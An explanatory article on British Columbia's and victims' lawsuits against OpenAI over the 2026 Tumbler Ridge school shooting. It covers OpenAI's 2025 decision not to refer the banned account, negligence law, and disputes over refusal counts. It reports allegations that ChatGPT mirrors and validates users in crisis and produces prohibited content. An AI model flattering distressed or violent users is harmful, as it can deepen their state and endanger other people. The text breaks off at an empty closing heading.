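# British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting

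## The shooting, the ChatGPT accounts and the lawsuits that followed

On 21 September 2026 the government of the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, in the US federal court in San Francisco. A ChatGPT user had killed eight people on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in the north of the province. The province alleges that, eight months before the attack, OpenAI knew enough about this person's conversations that it should have told the police. Victims, families and survivors make similar claims in 37 lawsuits in the same court (the private suits). By early December 2026 no court had ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

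The two sides do agree on the outline of what happened, and OpenAI has itself confirmed most of what concerns its own conduct.

### The attack

The 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and younger half-brother at their home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The usual death toll of eight excludes the shooter.

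Counts of the wounded vary. The Government of British Columbia gave the number as 27 in July, when it announced that it had hired lawyers. Canadian police had earlier put it at about 25, a figure that appears in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), and some news reports give "around two dozen". The province's number is probably the better one because it is the later of the two official counts, though the same release mistakenly places all eight deaths at the school, when two of them happened at the shooter's home.

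The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, polices Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs believe OpenAI should have called the RCMP, whose investigation of the attack was still open in December.

### What OpenAI has admitted

The fullest first-hand account is a letter of 26 February 2026 from Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Solomon and other ministers had met with the company two days earlier. O'Leary was defending her employer and was not writing under oath, but her letter puts OpenAI on record about the sequence of events.

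In June 2025 an automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account. OpenAI then sent the account to human reviewers, who had to determine whether the user had broken the company's usage policy and whether to pass the account or its conversations to the police. OpenAI found a violation and shut the account down. It did not refer the case to the police because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". She did not describe the conversations or name the people who made the decision.

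The public learned of the episode from the *Wall Street Journal* later in February. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of that reporting, employees had flagged the account over conversations that described gun violence, and about a dozen of them debated whether to alert the authorities before deciding against it. By 21 February, eleven days after the attack, Bloomberg had reported OpenAI's confirmation that it had detected and banned the account but had not referred it to the police. OpenAI has also said that it considered going to the police, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026), but the figure of about a dozen employees comes from the *Journal*. The plaintiffs allege that the reviewers wanted to call the RCMP and that people above them refused. OpenAI contests this account of the decision.

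After the ban, the shooter opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return did not detect her. O'Leary wrote that the company found the second account only after her name had become public, and that it then gave the account to the police. OpenAI did not contact the police about the shooter until after the attack.

O'Leary also acknowledged that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for referrals to allow for users who pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today". She dated the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months" before her letter, which suggests that OpenAI changed them after the ban but before the shooting. She did not say whether anyone had reviewed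 the accounts that OpenAI banned under the old criteria.

The date could matter in court. US federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a safety improvement to prove earlier negligence. The rule is meant to avoid punishing companies for fixing things, and it covers only improvements made after the injury.

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, The Canadian Press reported. He wrote that an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" the town had suffered. A spokesperson declined to add anything to the letter when Fortune asked. Nobody disputes that OpenAI did not alert the police. Whether the law required it to do so is a separate question, and Altman's letter did not admit that the decision was careless by expressing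 regret over it.

### The lawsuits, March to December 2026

The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who suffered a catastrophic brain injury in the shooting, were the first to sue. They filed on 9 March in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, which is a trial court. The Associated Press reported their central allegation, that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the shooter's use of ChatGPT to plan a mass killing. This allegation goes well beyond what the company has admitted.

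Seven weeks later, on 29 April, seven families, including the Gebalas, sued OpenAI and Altman personally in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. They accused the defendants of negligence, wrongful death, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and each family asked for a jury, according to National Post's *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Their lawyers said they were withdrawing the Gebalas' Canadian claim. Field (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*, that the families also alleged that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous. On the day of filing, Jay Edelson, the Chicago lawyer who leads the American side of their team, expected to ask for more than US$1 billion, according to Chiang (2026), in *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion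 in lawsuit against OpenAI*.

On Tuesday 7 July (CP24, *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*, 2026), Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, announced that the province had hired lawyers there and in California. At that stage, their task was to explore the options. The Government of British Columbia added that any case it brought would be separate from the families' suits. It would not be the first government to sue OpenAI, since Florida had done so in June over the company's marketing of ChatGPT as safe.

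Thirty more private suits were filed on Wednesday 2 September. The new plaintiffs had all been present at the shooting, and include students, teachers and a principal, according to Bond's (2026) report for the US broadcaster NPR, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The suits largely repeated the April claims and added allegations, which OpenAI called false, about which executives had decided against a referral. They brought the number of private claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

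By the province's account, an attempt at settlement had already failed. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said on 3 September that the new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation. He called this "inexcusable and disgraceful", according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Sharma had made a similar complaint when the suits were filed, saying in a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026) that OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts to address the harm".

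Both politicians belonged to a government that was about to sue, so they gave only one side's account of the talks. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that same week, speaking of the lawsuits in general, that the company had approached the litigation with respect for the families and would "continue to engage in good faith" with the legal process. A jury will probably never hear why the mediation broke down, because US courts mostly don't allow settlement talks as evidence of liability.

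OpenAI formally responded to the private suits by asking the court to dismiss them. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported on 18 September that the company had filed dozens of motions and wanted the cases tried in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. That would return the Gebalas to the court system where they had started.

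The province filed its own complaint three days later, on Monday 21 September, not in October as some secondary accounts say. AFP's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026), published that Monday, describes the filing as that day's news. So does Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026), which covers Sharma's news conference in Vancouver. Earlier that month, The Canadian Press reported Eby as saying that the province intended to join the litigation so long as this did not get in the families' way. It instead brought a separate suit, which Sharma described as "running parallel" to the families' suits.

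Two disputes over documents followed in the autumn, one in Canada and one in the United States. British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner, an independent official, had ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. By 30 October the company was contesting that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner's inquiry is separate from the California litigation.

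The latest step in the lawsuits came in the other dispute, over OpenAI and Altman's request that the San Francisco court keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. US court records are open by default, and a party that wants them sealed has to give specific reasons. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley held that the defendants had not done so. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for sealing and that the province opposed it, The Canadian Press reported. She set 8 December for the release. At the plaintiffs' request, she withheld a narrow set of passages that could help someone carry out an attack, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about how to file those under seal. She made no finding about OpenAI's fault.

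### How a US civil case moves, and what negligence requires

A civil case in federal court begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. None of the allegations has been proved at that point. The defendant can answer them one by one or, as OpenAI did with the private suits, file a motion to dismiss. If the motion challenges the legal claims, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. The judge may dismiss some claims and keep others, and often lets the plaintiff file an amended complaint. If the motion argues that the case belongs in another country, the judge can consider evidence outside the complaint, such as where the witnesses live. A dismissal on that ground usually moves the dispute elsewhere rather than ending it.

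A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim has decided only that it deserves a hearing. The claim then goes on to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, discovery would bring out OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025 and give a firmer answer on who read the conversations and who decided against a referral. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Most civil cases settle before trial. If a case does go to trial, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a far lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases.

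Negligence, the claim common to the province and the private suits, means liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care that the defendant owed. Courts in California and British Columbia word the test somewhat differently, but in both places it comes down to four elements:

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care for someone. Judges usually decide this, as a question of law.
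2. **Breach.** The defendant fell short of the care that a reasonable company would have taken, judged by what it knew or should have known at the time.
3. **Causation.** The failure led to the harm. The plaintiff has to connect the two in fact, and the harm must also be close enough to the failure for the law to hold the defendant responsible.
4. **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

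A plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and OpenAI can win by defeating any one of them. The agreed facts settle little of this. Nobody doubts that the families of the dead and the wounded suffered damage. OpenAI accepts that it reviewed the account and called no one, which gives plaintiffs a basis for arguing breach. But it remains open whether OpenAI owed the people of Tumbler Ridge a duty and whether a call would have changed anything. The province has a further difficulty with damage, because much of its loss is public money spent after the attack, and a government cannot always recover that from the party it blames.

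## What British Columbia alleges and what it asks for

The province's case is mostly about OpenAI's decision not to tell the RCMP about the shooter's conversations after its staff reviewed them and closed her account in June 2025. The province alleges that this decision was negligent, that senior executives made it against the advice of their own safety staff, and that a call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. It also alleges that ChatGPT was unsafe and that OpenAI presented it to the public as safe.

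### The parties and the legal claims

The province is suing both OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). When it announced in July that it had hired lawyers, the province hinted that it might pursue individuals by writing of holding "OpenAI and its decision-makers" accountable (Government of British Columbia, 2026). It named CFM Lawyers in Vancouver and Stranch, Jennings & Garvey, which it described as California-based. Neither firm represents the families, though Sharma said in September that the province's lawyers were in close contact with the families' Vancouver firm.

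According to Weichel's report on her news conference, Sharma said the province sued in San Francisco rather than in its own courts because San Francisco was where OpenAI decided not to report the shooter.

TechSpot described the legal claims as designing an unsafe product and acting negligently. A US complaint usually divides its claims into separate counts, each with its own legal test, but news reports of the filing did not list them. It is therefore unclear whether the province is pleading strict product liability, which would not require it to prove that OpenAI was careless, or negligent design, which would. Sharma told reporters that the suit would focus on the "failure to notify law enforcement", which suggests that the design claim is secondary.

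### From the flag to the attack

The province's allegations start with the flag on the shooter's first account. Sharma said the conversation was "so alarming that it triggered an internal review by OpenAI employees". OpenAI has admitted the review. After the *Wall Street Journal* published its story in February, the company added that the systems involved look for "misuses of our models in furtherance of violent activities", according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report.

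In July the province called the shooter's messages "explicit, flagged threats". But Sharma said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat records, so the province seems to have used the word "threats" without having read the messages. The province may turn out to be right, but OpenAI has admitted only that the account broke its usage policy, and a user can break a policy on violent content without threatening anybody.

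The province most needs to prove its next allegation, that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and the company's leadership refused. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* led its summary with the rejected recommendation, and Weichel described the same allegation. Both reports draw on the same complaint, so their agreement isn't evidence that the allegation is true. TechSpot reported that the province's evidence comes from OpenAI employees who spoke to the *Journal* after the shooting. Their names are not public.

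OpenAI's admission that it considered going to the police is equally consistent with the province's account and with one in which the reviewers disagreed among themselves and nobody senior overruled anyone. The debate among employees that the *Journal* reported does not establish who made the final decision.

The province alleges that Altman was among the executives who rejected the recommendation. Its claim against him personally may well depend on this, because under US law a chief executive is generally liable for a company's wrong only if he took part in it himself. If the internal messages show that the decision went no higher than two levels below him, the province could still win against OpenAI over the call it didn't make, but it would probably lose that claim against Altman.

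The province can use an account from anonymous employees to start its lawsuit because it doesn't have to prove the account yet. At trial, the same account would be nearly useless as evidence in its present form. A newspaper's quotation of an unnamed person is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, and OpenAI could not cross-examine the person quoted. The province would need testimony from the employees or the messages they sent in June 2025. It can demand both in discovery, but only if its case survives that long.

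Does the province need the overruling at all? Strictly speaking, no. A company answers for the carelessness of its employees, whether the careless person is a reviewer or the chief executive. But the allegation makes carelessness much easier to prove. Without it, OpenAI can argue that people are judging the decision in hindsight, knowing what the shooter later did. If OpenAI's own reviewers wanted to call the police at the time, hindsight is a much weaker excuse. (It would still not be a complete answer for the province, because a manager can reasonably disagree with a reviewer.)

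After the review, OpenAI closed the shooter's account, and she opened another. OpenAI has admitted both facts, and both help the province. The ban suggests that the company took the conversations seriously, and the second account shows how little the ban achieved. According to TechSpot and Bot Mutiny, the shooter used the new account to plan the attack. That remains an allegation, as OpenAI has confirmed the account but not the planning.

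The province then turns to the attack, in a sentence from the complaint that most of the coverage repeated in some form: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Some of the reporting is less careful than the province. TechSpot has it claiming that the shooting "would have been averted" if OpenAI had taken its reviewers' advice, but the sentence Weichel quoted uses only "could". The difference matters because a plaintiff in a negligence case has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's negligence. At some point the province will have to argue that a call would probably have prevented the shooting, and that depends on what the RCMP would have done with it.

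The province also alleges that OpenAI "stayed silent and assumed the risk" of whatever followed from management's decision. In law, "assumption of risk" usually refers to the defence that the injured person knowingly accepted a danger. The province instead appears to mean that OpenAI knew its silence might end badly and should therefore pay for the result.

The province's argument is strong on its own terms. OpenAI had built a system for finding users like this one, and it worked. The people responsible for judging such accounts read the conversations and, if the province is right, wanted to call the police. Calling would have been a very small burden for OpenAI, while not calling risked people's lives. OpenAI also cannot easily argue that referring an account like this was out of the question, because O'Leary has written that the company would refer the same account under its current criteria.

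### "Inadequate and unenforced"

As far as the coverage shows, the rest of the province's case concerns ChatGPT itself and what OpenAI told people about it. The province alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" and claimed to protect minors and the general public from ChatGPT's known dangers. The province says, "These protections were inadequate and unenforced."

"Inadequate" and "unenforced" are different accusations. A protection is inadequate if it would fail even when everyone followed it. OpenAI's old criteria for referrals could be an example, because the company later loosened them. A protection is unenforced if the company has a rule but doesn't apply it. The obvious example is the second account, which OpenAI's ban should have prevented. The published extracts from the complaint don't tie either word to these failures, but OpenAI has admitted the facts behind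 both, so the province can make the argument without relying on anonymous sources.

The province also alleges that ChatGPT has a "documented history" of disregarding its instructions by "continuing to mirror and validate users in crisis" and by producing content that OpenAI prohibits. Mirroring and validating here means reflecting a user's mood and beliefs back with approval. Chatbots have a known tendency to do this, partly because developers train them on human ratings and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Agreeing with a user who is angry or delusional can make things worse.

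This part of the case is harder to assess. A record of failures with other users can help show that OpenAI knew about a problem and should have fixed it, but it does not show that ChatGPT validated the shooter. In September, the province did not have the records needed to show that. OpenAI has since replied that ChatGPT refused her prompts more than 1,800 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

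It is also unclear how British Columbia intends to use the statements about safety. Florida has made such statements central to its suit, but none of the reports mentions a separate deception claim by British Columbia. The statements may be meant to support the negligence claim, on the reasoning that a company that tells the public it is guarding against a danger takes on some responsibility for doing so. Or the province may simply want a jury to hear them.

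### Money for the town and a court order

The province wants OpenAI to pay its past and future expenses for emergency response and community recovery, TechSpot reported. Those costs reportedly include mental health care and a replacement for Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, which began to be demolished in the summer. Reports on these claims give no total. The more than US$1 billion that Edelson mentioned in April was for the families he represents.

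Officials have said that any proceeds will support Tumbler Ridge, including the new school. A plaintiff can normally spend damages as it likes, so this is a political promise that people in the town would have to press the government to keep.

Some of these costs will be easier to connect to the shooting than others. Without the attack, the province would not have sent emergency crews to the school that day or paid for the counselling that followed. The new building is less straightforward, because the shooting left the old one standing and the decision to replace it came afterwards. Few people would expect children to go back to those classrooms, but OpenAI will probably ask whether it should pay for an entire new school, which may also be better than the old one. For future costs, the province will have to estimate how much care people will need over many years.

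In its July announcement, the province compared the planned lawsuit to its earlier cases against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies. The comparison makes political sense because the government also wanted those companies to bear public costs. It is weaker legally because British Columbia passed special statutes that gave it a right to recover its health care costs from tobacco and opioid companies. It passed the opioid statute shortly after it had sued.

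Besides money, the province is asking for an injunction, a court order that requires a party to do something or stop doing it. According to TechSpot, the order would require OpenAI to change how it detects and responds to conversations involving threats of violence. The reports don't give proposed terms, but an order might cover when OpenAI must make a referral, how quickly someone must review a flagged account, or what the company does to keep banned users from coming back. The province will eventually have to be specific, because federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do.

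Such an order could matter more than the money to people outside Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI would probably find it awkward to run a separate review system for British Columbia, so a rule imposed in this case might also cover ChatGPT users elsewhere. Seeking one is also a practical reason to sue in California, where the court has direct power over the company and can punish it for disobeying.

But to get an injunction, the province has to show that it faces future harm, because courts don't issue injunctions to punish past conduct. OpenAI can point out that it has already loosened its criteria for referrals. The province appears ready to answer with its allegation that Altman promised reforms when he apologised in April and never followed through, despite the attorney general's efforts to engage with the company.

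The strength of this answer depends on which promises the province means, and the coverage does not specify them. In early September, Sharma complained that the commitments of Altman and O'Leary had "yet to be matched by meaningful action for the people most affected", according to the Government of British Columbia. That sounds like a complaint about help for the town. If OpenAI has failed to help Tumbler Ridge recover, the province has good reason to be angry, but that failure would do little to prove that the company's threat detection still needs a judge to supervise it. Evidence that the company is not applying the new criteria would support that claim far better.

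The apology may not help the province much either. In the passage published in Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge* (2026), Altman did not write that he had made the decision himself, or that anyone had advised otherwise. The letter might also help the province less in its own courts than in San Francisco, because under a 2006 British Columbia law, an apology is not an admission of fault and plaintiffs generally cannot use one as evidence of fault.

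### Where the private suits go further

The families and survivors give much the same account of June 2025 as the province does, but they accuse OpenAI of more. The seven families who sued in April brought wrongful death claims, which compensate close relatives for their own loss when someone dies through another's fault. Reports of the province's suit mention no such claim, as expected, since the province isn't a relative of anyone who died.

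The families also accuse OpenAI and Altman of aiding and abetting a mass shooting. This is a much more serious charge than negligence, which means failing to notice or act on a danger that the company should have dealt with. Aiding and abetting means knowing about a wrong and giving substantial help. Nothing in the coverage attributes this claim to the province, and the province's reported case doesn't depend on it.

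A smaller difference concerns why OpenAI's leaders supposedly refused. In the 30 suits filed in September, survivors allege that officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's recommendations, according to MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026). They add that Altman and his team "knew what silence meant for the citizens of Tumbler Ridge". OpenAI says the new allegations about who made the decision are false. The province also alleges that executives overruled safety staff, but the reports of its complaint give no motive and do not mention public relations. A negligence claim does not require proof of motive, but motive can affect how a jury sees the defendant, and in California proof of conscious disregard for safety can allow punitive damages.

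The table compares the main theories as news reports describe them. "Not reported" means the coverage does not attribute the theory to the province, though the complaint may still include it.

| Theory or allegation | Private suits | The province |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's design was unsafe | Yes | Yes |
| Leaders overruled safety staff | Yes, with public relations officials playing a part | Yes, with Altman among those who refused |
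| OpenAI put its image ahead of public safety | Yes, in the September suits | Not reported |
| Wrongful death | Yes, in the April suits | Not reported |
| Aiding and abetting a mass shooting | Yes | Not reported |
| OpenAI should repay public spending after the attack | No, they claim for their own losses | Yes |

British Columbia may also allege that updates to ChatGPT in the fall of 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. OpenAI disputed this claim in its 7 December motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's account of the motion refers to "the plaintiffs" as a group, which includes the province, the victims and their families, so the claim may come from the private suits alone. If true, it would considerably strengthen the design case, because the updates would have come after OpenAI had already banned the shooter once.

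## How OpenAI answers

OpenAI mainly argues that the law did not require it to tell the police about the shooter. If the court agrees, the claims over its failure to do so fail, regardless of what the reviewers thought in June 2025 or who overruled them. The company also argues that the shooter's account did not meet its standard for a referral, that ChatGPT mostly behaved as intended, and that courts in British Columbia should hear the dispute.

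These arguments don't all have to succeed or be fully consistent with one another. A defendant can deny that it owed a duty of care and also argue that, if it did owe one, it took reasonable care.

OpenAI made the duty argument in a motion to dismiss all the lawsuits, which numbered 41 by November and included one from the local school district, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. McIntyre's article of 19 November dates the motion to the previous day, but Bot Mutiny, summarising a TechCrunch report, dates it to 7 December. Both describe the same duty argument, so they probably concern the same motion or two versions of it. Either way, OpenAI had made the argument by mid-November, before Judge Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed.

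### No duty to make the call

US law doesn't usually hold people liable for what others choose to do. Loyola Marymount University reported that Colin Doyle, a law professor there, told CBC News that the legal system generally "disfavors" holding a company responsible for the "independent actions of others". Someone who overhears a threat in a bar and tells nobody may have behaved badly, but the victim's family generally can't sue them.

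OpenAI wants the court to start from this rule. The shooter carried out the attack, and OpenAI's alleged wrong was to stay silent. The rule has exceptions, the best known of which obliges therapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, but OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. (It also claims free speech protection for chatbot conversations, though that seems a better answer to complaints about what ChatGPT wrote than to complaints about a call nobody made.)

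The comparison with the bar is a bit generous to OpenAI. Unlike the person in the bar, OpenAI supplied the other half of the conversation and employed staff to look out for threats. The hardest legal question in the case is whether these differences create a duty.

OpenAI has taken the same position elsewhere. A woman is suing it in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what that shooter planned and had no duty to warn. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the shooter's account and banned her. The claim that it had no duty to warn does not depend on what OpenAI knew, which probably explains why the company relies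 on it so heavily here.

### How the apology fits

In April, Altman apologized for not alerting the police, which may seem to contradict his lawyers' current argument that OpenAI never had to alert them.

The chief executive's apology can be sincere and OpenAI's lawyers can still be right about the law, because people often regret decisions they were legally free to make. A judge decides whether a duty exists by looking at statutes and earlier cases, and an executive's regret doesn't change what those require.

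The letter could matter more if the case reaches the question of breach, because a jury that hears that Altman regretted the decision may more readily believe that a reasonable company would have decided differently. OpenAI would reply that he was writing with hindsight.

If, as OpenAI argues, it owes no duty to people its users might attack, the looser referral criteria that O'Leary described are voluntary. OpenAI could tighten them again, and people hurt as a result would have trouble suing.

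### "Credible and imminent"

If the court finds a duty, OpenAI can still rely on its position that the June 2025 conversations did not show the "credible and imminent" planning its standard required. The attack came eight months later, which gives some support to the claim that it was not imminent in June but does not prove it, because reviewers have to judge a threat by what they can see at the time.

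OpenAI's best argument is about scale. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, has described the task as finding signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the "vast majority" of more than a billion users, according to MobileSyrup (2026). Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel or are furious with someone. A low threshold for alerting police would send officers to the homes of many people who were never going to hurt anyone, and some users in distress might stop talking about it. Setting a high threshold for these reasons isn't obviously careless.

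OpenAI also has a fair point about the second account. The shooter opened it only after the ban, so the reviewers in June could not have considered anything she wrote there. The plaintiffs can still blame OpenAI for failing to catch a banned user who came back, but that is a different failure from reading a threat and ignoring it.

One way for the plaintiffs to attack the threshold defence is to argue that OpenAI misapplied its own standard. According to McIntyre, they allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The families' Vancouver law firm goes further, saying the safety team identified "a credible threat of imminent gun violence". If the reviewers called the threat credible but not imminent, whoever turned down their recommendation may have applied the standard correctly. If they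 called it both, it is hard to see how the account fell short of the standard.

The label on the original flag, which one of the April suits quotes as "gun violence activity and planning", won't settle this. A label like that is the software's classification of the material, and reviewers still have to decide whether it is correct.

The other attack is that OpenAI's threshold may itself have been careless. OpenAI wrote the threshold, and a company doesn't prove that it took reasonable care by showing that it followed its own rule. O'Leary's letter makes this easier to argue, since she acknowledged that the company later stopped requiring a target, a means and a time.

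### Kwon on who makes the decision

On 2 September, the day survivors filed the 30 new suits, Kwon gave OpenAI's fullest public account of its internal process. Kwon said the people responsible work in OpenAI's legal department and its intelligence and investigations team, and that they use automated systems that leave "the toughest calls to human judgment", under standards meant to limit individual discretion. Kwon called the standards for reporting a user "hard-to-define" and conceded that the judgment "is not infallible", as quoted in CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026).

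That concession is probably sensible, because negligence law does not require a company to be right every time. OpenAI can admit that its reviewers sometimes make mistakes without admitting carelessness in this case. The phrase "hard-to-define" is more awkward for OpenAI. It supports the argument that reasonable people could disagree about the account, but it weakens any suggestion that the account clearly fell below a settled threshold.

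Kwon also rejected the claim by plaintiffs in the new suits that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, controlled the decision and that the company put its reputation first. According to Claims Journal, Kwon said it was "absolutely false to say Chris Lehane was involved with our original referral decision" and that the investigators do not report to Lehane "in any way". Kwon called it "completely untrue" that "political" or "public relations" factors had played a part.

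The denial about Lehane deserves some weight because it is specific enough that a single email could disprove it if it is false. But in the published passages, Kwon did not name the person who made the decision or deny that somebody senior had overruled the reviewers. The province blames Altman and other executives, so its account could still be true even if Kwon is right about Lehane.

Kwon's description of the process may also matter in discovery. US law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers when the purpose is legal advice. Since the legal department helps decide on referrals, OpenAI may try to withhold some of the messages from June 2025. The plaintiffs would answer that whether to call the police is an ordinary safety decision, and that involving a lawyer doesn't make the messages about it privileged.

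### What ChatGPT did, in numbers

OpenAI responds to the design claims, which concern ChatGPT's replies, by accusing the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter more than 1,800 times and pointed her to professional help more than 500 times. It also says her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent after updates in autumn 2025. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the TechCrunch report, which does not give the total number of prompts or the period the counts cover.

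Figures like these would normally do little to support a motion to dismiss, because the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. But the province has obtained the chat logs it lacked in September and attached the complete set to its complaint. US courts treat an attachment as part of the complaint, so Corley can read the conversations herself and need not accept either side's description where they plainly contradict it.

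If the count of 1,800 refusals is right, ChatGPT often refused the shooter's requests. But the share of prompts it refused matters more than the count. McIntyre describes the logs as containing thousands of messages, so that share could vary widely. If the shooter sent 3,000 prompts, ChatGPT refused about 60 percent of them and answered 1,200. If she sent 18,000, it refused 10 percent and answered more than 16,000.

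Even a high share of refusals would not show what the answers contained. Someone who asks for the same thing ten times and succeeds only on the last attempt gets nine refusals and one answer, and the plaintiffs will be suing over the answer. Some of the refusals may also have had nothing to do with violence, because ChatGPT declines requests on many subjects.

The number could even hurt OpenAI, because 1,800 refusals would give the company many reasons to look at the user's account. The dates of the refusals may matter more than the total. If many came after June 2025, on her second account, the province can ask why none of them led anyone at OpenAI to notice her.

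The 500 recommendations of professional help would show that ChatGPT often recognized distress and responded roughly as OpenAI wanted. They would not show whether the shooter took the advice, or what else ChatGPT wrote in the same replies. OpenAI used a similar figure in 2025, when the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued over his suicide. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that a "full reading" of the chats cleared the company, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A full reading is the right test, but it has to include more than the replies that recommended help.

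Corley has said that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". ChatGPT's hundreds of suggestions to get help are clearly relevant to that issue, but much less relevant to OpenAI's failure to call the police, since telling a user to see a counsellor doesn't warn anybody else.

The fall in the shooter's use of ChatGPT is probably the most helpful of the figures for OpenAI, because it counters the claim that the autumn updates made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI says she received a series of "safe completions", its term for replies that give as much help as is safe and leave out the dangerous part. It says she then wrote that she did not like the newer updates and would use another AI model, and that her use dropped. If the logs support this account, her words are good evidence that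 the updates made ChatGPT more restrictive with her. The drop could also help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT had little influence on her in the months before the attack.

Still, someone whose use fell 90 percent from 100 messages a day would be sending ten a day, and a few exchanges shortly before an attack could matter more than hundreds of earlier ones. The drop also doesn't change what ChatGPT had told her before the autumn. Since OpenAI had closed her first account in June, she was presumably writing these messages from her second account.

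TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny the chatbot's conduct. Even if the plaintiffs picked the worst replies, as OpenAI says, ChatGPT may still have written them. Outsiders can't yet check either side's selection against the complete logs, which are not public while the parties prepare a further sealing request.

### A case for British Columbia's courts

OpenAI's remaining argument is that the private suits belong in Canada. By 2 September, it had asked the court to send them there, arguing that a California court cannot summon the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who could testify, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). In motions that Weichel reported later that month, OpenAI wrote that the shooting "implicates" local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools.

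That list also suggests how OpenAI might defend itself at trial. The institutions on it might have stopped the shooter, and some of them answer to the government that is now suing. A trial in British Columbia would make it easier for OpenAI to compare their conduct with its own.

OpenAI also argues that evidence would be easier to compel in Canada. The plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI is contesting the privacy commissioner's order for documents there, which came only after the company had not complied with an earlier request, according to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI is entitled to contest the order, and a regulator's powers differ from those of a trial court. But the plaintiffs have reason to doubt that moving the cases to Canada would get them OpenAI's own records any faster.

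## What is known of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT

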